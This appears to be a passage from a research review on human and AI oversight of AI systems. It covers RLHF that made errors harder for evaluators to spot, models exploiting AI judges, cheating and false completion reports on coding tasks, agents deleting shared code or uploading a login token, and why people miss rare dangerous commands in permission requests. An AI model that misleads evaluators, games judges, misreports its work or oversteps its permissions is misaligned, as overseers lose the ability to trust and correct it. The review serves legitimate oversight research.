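In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long text. They could see the text, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Wen and colleagues had already dropped applicants who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. For each task, they used 250 problems and compared the model's outputs before and after training. Evaluators did not know which version they were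 judging and never saw the same problem twice.

Having people rate outputs during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues automated the scoring. For the reading task, they used two scoring programs, one that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests.

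| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column shows the over-reliance rate, though Wen and colleagues call it the false positive rate. In the first row, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

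Evaluators were no less careful with programs the model wrote after training, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540 on earlier ones. The later programs were harder to judge because their logic was more tangled and they had fewer separate functions. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before this training passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the fault easy to find. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence.

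### Doubts about the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious problems with the training in the reading task. The code had cut the texts so short that, as judged by GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The scoring programs did not receive the texts at all. Training under these conditions could make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

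Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena signal, using the full texts, a newer model and a prompt that let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They report that Wen's team defended the cuts as realistic because human raters often lack time to check a long text. That is a reasonable defence of cutting the texts for the scoring programs, but it does not explain why the model answering the question should also lack the full text.

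Part of the original result still holds despite the critique. People did approve more wrong outputs after the model was trained, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The original study therefore shows that training can make errors harder for people to see, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training does so. There seems to be no later replication with human evaluators.

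In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied the human ratings used in training. Wu secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test, Wu corrupted the ratings used to train scoring programs. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the ratings halved the strength of the training signal, while the usual measure of a scoring program's accuracy hardly changed. A developer who relied on that measure could therefore miss a serious problem with the ratings.

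### Newer tests with AI judges

AI models now do much of the rating, so researchers have also tested whether models learn to exploit AI judges during training. In Zhou's main experiment, a small model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and then trained on those judgments. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When the model could do so, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 9 percentage points.

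Other judges also missed many of these errors. Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to three models from different developers, and all three approved 55% of them.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that better judges were fooled less. With one weak judge, approval rose from 62% to 100% during training while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With the strongest judge, approval rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy ended where it had started. Even a good judge approved a solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

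*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a Gemini model on harder mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. When a critic argued against each answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. But this worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words, because otherwise it learned to win by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments.

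These results support the mechanism Wen and colleagues proposed, but they do not show how often people would miss the same errors. For example, a person checking the sum of 5, 8 and 28 would probably reject 31.

### Errors in AI-written safety research

AI companies increasingly use AI to do research, including research on AI safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026, researchers at AISI argue that such safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors, even if the AI is not trying to sabotage it. They imagine a developer using one generation of AI to assess whether the next is scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

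Researchers can't test this directly by deploying a dangerous system and seeing what happens, so they rely on substitutes of uncertain relevance, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They also have to combine many results that may share a flaw. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to 10%.

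Human researchers make such errors too, but the AISI researchers give five reasons why reviewers may find it harder to catch them in AI-written work:

- Training on human approval leaves the errors that people tend to miss.
- AI makes strange mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.
- AI systems with similar training may repeat one another's errors.
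- AI can produce more research than people can carefully check.
- Some of the arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. The AISI researchers argue that safety researchers cannot rely on this, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

Much of this has not been measured. The paper cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. Those figures show that AI systems often produce bad work, but the testers caught it. The AISI researchers acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The experiments with human and AI judges support the argument about training on approval, but only for reading, programming and mathematics.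 Shi and colleagues found that two models' mistakes overlapped, which is some evidence of shared errors. Nobody has compared how many errors survive review in AI-written and human-written safety research.

The AISI researchers propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. This would be a useful start, but because the errors would be planted, the hit rate might again be too optimistic.

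### Where better training signals and automatic checks work

Developers may be able to avoid these errors by training on something more reliable than approval. This works well when a computer can check the whole answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, accuracy rose and people were misled far less often. In Zhou's experiment, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by about 3 points without inflating the judge's approval. Wang found a gain of 5.4 points for the larger of two models but no clear gain for the smaller one. AI judges can also reliably check outputs against a known answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) gave several AI judges the correct answers and compared their verdicts with people's on 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after. No judge accepted an answer that people had rejected.

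An automatic check that covers only part of the task can cause the same problem as a human rater. Wen and colleagues used two simple tests as a training signal, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed others. Venkat and Anjali describe another kind of gap with a made-up example in which someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The system counts the records that name the state and answers 2. The right answer is 213, but most of the relevant records don't name the state because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The query runs without an error and correctly counts the matching records, so checking either the query or the count would not reveal the mistake.

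Developers can also improve the judge. Zhou found that an AI judge approved 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and compare it, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A judge that works independently will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself. A judge that can solve only 30% could accept up to 70% of the wrong answers, though it might accept far fewer if its mistakes differ from those in the answers it checks.

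Another option is to give less weight to ratings that seem biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to estimate whether each rating reflected a known bias, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often, even when three-quarters of the ratings favoured the biased one. But the biased ratings were simulated, and the researchers already knew which answers were right. The method also cannot correct for a mistake that neither people nor the AI model recognises as a bias.

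Automatic checks can cover some safety research, such as proofs and code, but they cannot settle whether people can learn much about one model from an experiment on another. The AISI researchers consider training AI on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will also learn to design good new ones. People would still need a reliable way to judge the new tests to confirm that the AI had learned this.

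## Supervising AI agents as they work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Its supervisor may have hundreds of actions to follow, most of them harmless, and has to choose which to examine and when, whereas someone judging a chatbot's answer has a single output to look at.

The agent also changes things as it works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which AI agents at the company deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. A person who reviews the work only at the end cannot prevent such actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop an action before it does harm, from slower kinds, in which developers study a system over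 days or weeks and then redesign it.

Both kinds of supervision become harder as agents produce more work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they began using agents. At 500 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines would take a 40-hour week. Developers therefore have to choose what to review, and they may spend hours reading sound work before they find a serious mistake.

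### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed more signals as their watch went on. In an experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened only 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

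People also miss more targets when targets are scarce, even over short periods. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom found anything tended to give up each search sooner.

In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that making targets rarer mainly changed people's response bias and had little effect on their sensitivity. People missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms. This reluctance to raise an alarm is dangerous when a miss would do great harm, as with a command that wipes a database.

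Some of these misses may happen because people respond too quickly. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect of scarcity nearly disappeared in their version of the task when people could correct their last response. Someone who has already approved fifty of an agent's actions may also click "approve" before thinking, but they can't always undo what the agent does next.

Nobody appears to have tested the scarcity effect with AI agents by varying only how often an agent does something dangerous. There is more evidence that attention declines over time, though some of it is slight. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the AI's work. Anthropic ran a much larger experiment.

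### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93%. A user who read every request closely would also approve 97% of them if 97% were safe, so these high approval rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, but they may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted.

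Many users also choose to see fewer requests. By Anthropic's count, 62% have switched off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can delete files or change settings. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

To find out what people miss when they review an AI agent's permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model decides whether to block an action.

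| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89.0%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so blocking every command that either of them rejected would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

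The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be with a real project. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones is unknown. Still, they caught fewer than 14% of the commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, which is strong evidence that permission requests offer little protection when people work in this way.

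About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline Mackworth found, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the command appeared. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether testers would have caught a larger share if such commands had been common.

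An automatic filter could increase the share of dangerous actions among those that people review. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the filter blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At those rates, the filter would flag about 40 safe actions and 8 dangerous ones. If people reviewed only the flagged actions, about one in six of those would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand without the filter. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without review.

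Auto mode relies on people even less. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for another approach by itself, and the program goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment gives some reason to doubt that people would catch much by approving one command at a time.

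The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes testing supervisors by planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's work. A supervisor who misses them could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into luggage scans. Canaries might also improve attention, since Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Nobody seems to have tried this with people supervising agents. The paper also warns that employers could use the results for workplace surveillance.

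### Developers' shortcuts

The position paper's main claim, that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires, rests partly on a study of how developers review agents' work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put much of their effort into writing a plan with it beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards, and used shortcuts to make the review manageable.

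One shortcut was to treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One developer said they looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent keeps to the plan. Another developer in the same study had seen an agent make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one, which left the project inconsistent. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also concentrated on planning, but they kept the plan in view throughout the work because they did not trust agents to remember it. One described agents as "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

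Developers also took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. But code can pass its tests and still be wrong, as happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. The agent may also have written the tests itself. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. Somebody would then have to check that the tests covered everything the software should do, which can be as hard as reading the code.

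Developers trusted agents most in areas they knew least. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their results agreed. But two agents may make the same mistakes, as the models tested by Shi and colleagues often did.

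These are self-reports, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer insisted on approving every line of serious work, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers could skip live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks. Skipping it may therefore be riskier now that companies encourage users to leave agents running for hours.

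The interviews also don't show that anyone's ability to oversee AI had declined, although the position paper cites them as evidence that it had. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed each developer once and describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to review. A study of Polish endoscopists, which the position paper also cites, is more relevant. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

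### Checking the agent's record

Experiments can show whether the shortcuts lead people to miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, while others produced evidence of it but misread it.

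A fuller record of an agent's steps does not necessarily help people supervise it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made up an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

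In the second study, people judged finished work using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which is much like judging the work by the plan.

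Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. In the third study, people judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. Accuracy rose only because people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

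People found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. The difference in confidence is uncertain because it comes from only 11 missed errors per display. One likely cause is that the display relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

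### Reviewing with an audit agent

Another approach is to give the reviewer an AI that can search the record. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a research system that saves its code, data and reasoning at every step, along with audit agents that can trace a claim back to this record or rerun an analysis. The system wrote a paper about its work on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and the researchers then inserted errors that misrepresented its results. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved record and an audit agent.

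| Results | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues summarise this as finding 14 times as many errors. That ratio is very unstable because the four reviewers without the audit agent found only one inserted error between them, and a second would have halved the ratio. With groups this small, even the clearest possible result, with everyone in one group beating everyone in the other, would occur by chance about once in 35 experiments. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but it needs to be tested in a bigger trial.

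The reviewers with the audit agent also reported 19 problems that matched no inserted error. Some may have been real faults in the paper and others false alarms. The reviewers did filter out some of the agent's objections. For example, one pointed to a figure that contradicted the agent's claim of a numerical error, and the agent withdrew the claim. But the experiment did not test the audit agent alone, so it cannot show whether the reviewers added anything. One group also had both the saved record and the agent, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

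In a separate test without people, Queen and colleagues falsified 25 of 50 claims about another project and asked an AI auditor to find them. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of flags that were correct, and equals 1 when both are perfect. The auditor scored 0.97 with the full record and 0.27 with only the written report. Outside reviewers often lack such a record. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 AI research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

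## Whether such experiments should guide AI safety work

Experiments on human oversight compete for money and researchers with other work on AI safety, such as building tools that read a model's internal states. The case for running them goes back to Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* and has four premises:

1. Making AI safe depends on human judgement.
2. That judgement fails in ways that only experiments can reveal.
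3. What researchers learn from today's experiments will still hold for later AI systems.
4. Developers and regulators would act differently if they knew the results.

The argument depends on all four premises, but each can have exceptions. Experiments cost little compared with training a leading AI model, so they could be worthwhile even if they only occasionally exposed a bad method before people relied on it.

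### Whether AI could replace human judges

To make AI safe, people have to decide what a system should do and check whether it has done it. An AI might take over much of the checking, but it is harder to see how it could take over the decision. Irving and Askell call a system aligned if it reliably does what people want. They suggest that "what people want" could mean the answer someone would give with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. An AI might predict that answer, but the standard would still be a human judgement, even though nobody could actually make it.

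In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues argue that developers also depend on people to check AI's work, and they list five weaknesses that research should address. People's judgements are biased and shift with context. People also disagree about values, have limited attention, struggle to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and often lack the expertise to verify an AI's work. Experiments with an answer key are well suited to studying limits of attention and expertise, but are less useful for contested values, which have no agreed key.

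The argument against this premise is that better judges than people are coming. AI models already do much of the rating in training, and computers can check formal proofs without human judgement. People also get tired and can be manipulated. One reader of a post by Jain and colleagues argued that leaving control of an AI to people in the physical world "exposes it to more manipulation" than building the control into the AI's own decision-making. This objection is serious because an AI may be able to persuade an overseer but cannot persuade a fixed rule. But somebody still has to choose the rule and confirm that the AI follows it, so people would make fewer judgements, each of which would matter more.

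*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can take over one of the harder judgements, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of these pairs, while other researchers did so in an estimated 77%.

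With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. The human figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues estimated it by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair. When they counted only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

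The researchers' lead over the models comes from cases that people found unusually clear. Before the discussions and the filtering, people agreed only 53% of the time. The answer key consists of researchers' opinions, so a model that disagreed with it might have been right about which project would turn out better. One reader of *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

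The models' weakness may also be easy to fix. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those were among the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found signs that models give too much weight to how closely such proposals answer the question, and they think future models could catch up with people. Even then, the only evidence of this would be people's opinions, unless someone carried out the research and compared the results.

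Tools that read a model's internal states could reduce this dependence, because they provide evidence of what the model is doing instead of relying on whether its output seems good. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support the company's monitors on live systems, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

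One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. This weakens the case for experiments in which people read an AI's explanation and decide whether to believe it, because the explanation may leave out more and more of what matters.

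New oversight tools also create a need for different experiments, because people have to interpret their output. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and had four teams investigate it without telling them what the aim was. Three teams found it. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Four teams are too few to show which tool helped, but the design gives experimenters a known answer about what a model is trying to do, which they usually lack.

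Some safety researchers think that current methods will be enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

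A good argument for such optimism is that today's models mostly behave well, and each generation can help check the next, which is only slightly more capable. People therefore never have to judge a system far beyond them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a plan of this kind. At first, people choose the research directions and draw the overall conclusions from the evidence. Later, they act more like a funding body that assesses the results of a grant.

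The plan needs reliable judgements at every step. If the safety assessment of each generation independently has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad assessment over ten generations is about 40%. The true figure may be far below 5%, or a later generation might find the mistake in time, but neither is safe to assume without testing how well people and their AI helpers detect bad assessments.

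### Whether experiments are needed to find the failures

Decades of psychological research on errors of judgement don't give a developer enough guidance, because the known tendencies often have opposite effects. People accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers to trap puzzles, but in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues they gave a calibrated AI too little weight. A developer who knew about both automation bias and overconfidence could not have predicted which would dominate in a new product.

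Common sense is not a much better guide to AI safety work than such experiments. In some experiments, explanations made people accept right and wrong answers alike, although common sense suggests that explanations should help people spot mistakes. Asking users what helps is not enough either, because the exercises that Ghosh and colleagues' participants found most helpful did not make them significantly more accurate.

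Another approach, from theory, is to interpret people's feedback using a mathematical model of what they believe the AI did, as Lang and Forré (2025) propose in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Suppose an agent installs a program, hides the error messages and reports success, and the rater approves. Training directly on that approval rewards the agent for hiding errors. If the developer knew that the rater believed there were no errors, they could conclude that the rater wanted an installation without errors.

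This could correct some mistakes without making anyone a better judge. But the developer has to know what raters believe, and a wrong guess could add a new error. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) found that feedback can reflect people's mistaken beliefs about how the world works as well as what they want, and that standard training methods can confuse the two. For instance, someone who wrongly thinks a bridge is icy may prefer a robot that takes the long way round, and the robot may learn that the person dislikes bridges. Better theory therefore increases the need for data on what real people believe, which developers can get from experiments.

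Researchers could also save money by using AI models in place of human judges, as Kenton and colleagues did in their debate experiments. The results can be misleading, however. Carro and colleagues' debates helped people but made the small model Gemma much less accurate, so a developer who had tested only Gemma would have concluded that debate hurts judges' accuracy.

The word "only" in the second premise is still too strong. Mathematicians can find flaws in an oversight protocol without recruiting participants. Accident reports, such as those on the grounding of the Royal Majesty, also reveal failures, but only after the harm. Records of everyday use can reveal failures too, though they seldom show whether the output a user approved was right. Experiments are valuable because they can reveal a failure early and check the output against a known answer.

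### From the laboratory to later systems

Laboratory findings in psychology carry over to ordinary life unevenly. In 2012 Gregory Mitchell made 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results, drawn from 82 meta-analyses. Findings about people at work carried over best, while findings in social psychology were the most likely to reverse direction outside the laboratory. Large effects carried over more reliably than small ones. Oversight is a kind of work, so findings about it may carry over relatively well, but many of the effects in oversight experiments are small or have wide margins of error.

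Many participants have been online workers, whereas specialists will often make the important decisions about AI. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. In the studies by Agarwal and colleagues, members of the public mainly trusted their own evidence too much, while radiologists mainly trusted the AI too little. A tool built to correct the public's mistake might not help the radiologists.

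Developers also don't have to use average people as judges. Irving and Askell point to a forecasting tournament in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped experimenters could find or train similar "superjudges" for AI debates. If they can, a single test of ordinary participants underestimates what a selected team could do. To find out, experimenters would have to test the same people repeatedly and on several subjects, since skill at judging arguments about medicine may not extend to software.

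Differences in stakes and workload could also make professionals better or worse at overseeing AI than experiment participants. Participants usually have little to lose, and when Shaw and Nave added payment and feedback, people rejected twice as much of a chatbot's faulty advice. Professionals may therefore do better than unpaid volunteers, but they also have deadlines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that someone using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions and anticipating the consequences. This is harder than the job of a participant who only has to find errors.

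Experimenters usually make the AI wrong much more often than a good product would be, because observing even a few errors would otherwise take thousands of trials. In visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, making targets rare changed people's readiness to report a target far more than their ability to tell targets from other objects (their sensitivity, or d'). Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of errors by AI agents. If it is, estimates of sensitivity should carry over to real use better than hit rates do.

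*Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Almost every experiment with an answer key uses crisp tasks, while many decisions about whether an AI is safe are fuzzy. How well people judge answers to contract-law questions may therefore be weak evidence of how well they can judge whether a set of honesty tests justifies releasing a model.

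Forecasting could partly avoid this problem, because people judge forecasts before anyone knows the answer, and their judgements can be checked later. Experimenters could ask overseers to judge an AI's predictions about unfinished research, then score those judgements when the results come in. This would not cover questions that are never settled, or those whose answers become known only after a disaster.

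Models also change faster than researchers publish. Recchia and colleagues reported results in 2025 for a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, make different ones, or give more convincing arguments for them, and any of these could change how often people notice the mistakes.

A sceptical psychologist could go further and doubt that the findings would replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology experiments. About 97% of the originals had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. Studies of oversight also have the weakness that they often test many people on very few AI errors. In the main trial by Recchia and colleagues, the finding that web research strengthened wrong beliefs rests on 12 wrong answers from one model. Recruiting more participants would not show whether the effect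 holds for other wrong answers. The sceptic could add that results depend on details of the wording, display and task, and that no theory predicts which details matter. If so, each experiment would be informative about only one product for a few months.

Irving and Askell have a good partial answer to the objection that laboratory experiments are too artificial to guide AI safety work. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in everyday life, so an artificial setting is a drawback for them. A developer wants a procedure that works and can change the workplace to fit it. If paid, trained overseers do well with one kind of display, the developer can adopt the same pay, training and display. Even a finding that applies to only one product is useful to whoever is about to release it. Developers can choose and train their overseers, but they have less control over the mistakes that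 a future AI will make.

### False assurance

Irving and Askell worried mainly that an experiment would suggest a safety method works when it does not, which could lead a developer to trust the method and release a dangerous system. They also worried that an experiment would make a good method look ineffective, but that mistake usually only wastes time.

False assurance could arise even if every researcher is careful. Suppose researchers test 20 protocols, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of producing a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one will appear to work is about 64%. Retesting the winning protocol on new questions would mostly solve this problem, but rare failures could still go undetected. An overseer who catches all of 300 planted errors could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 1 in 100 errors of the same kind. That rate is too high to ignore if a system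 takes thousands of risky actions.

A larger danger is that the AI in the experiment isn't trying to mislead anyone. A safety researcher might reasonably say that tests with clumsy human liars, or with AI advisers that make honest mistakes, omit the most important case, a capable AI deliberately deceiving its overseers. To test that case, developers would need to train AI advisers to mislead people in controlled experiments, as Roger proposed for open consultancy.

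One of Irving and Askell's replies to their own worries is that comparisons may carry over to future systems even where absolute scores do not. An experiment can't show that a form of debate will be right 90% of the time with those systems, but a form that reliably beats another today may still beat it later.

Whether such experiments should guide AI safety work depends on what researchers compare. For example, overseers using protocol A might catch 80% of wrong outputs and reject 20% of right ones, while those using protocol B might catch 50% and reject 5%.

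| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy with protocol A | Accuracy with protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 73% |
| 33% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 93% |

An experimenter who made half the outputs wrong would recommend A, but a company whose AI is wrong 5% of the time would get more correct verdicts from B. The two protocols have almost the same d', about 1.7 for A and 1.6 for B, and differ mainly in how readily people object. A developer could safely apply the experiment's ranking to a new system only if one protocol had both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate, and kept both advantages with that system. If experimenters publish both rates, a developer can at least recalculate the result for a different error rate and account for how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm.

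The results of these comparisons may also change with the judge or the AI. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped with some pairings of AI models but not others. Irving and Askell's claim is therefore plausible for large differences found with several kinds of judges and systems, but there is little reason to rely on a small difference from a single study.

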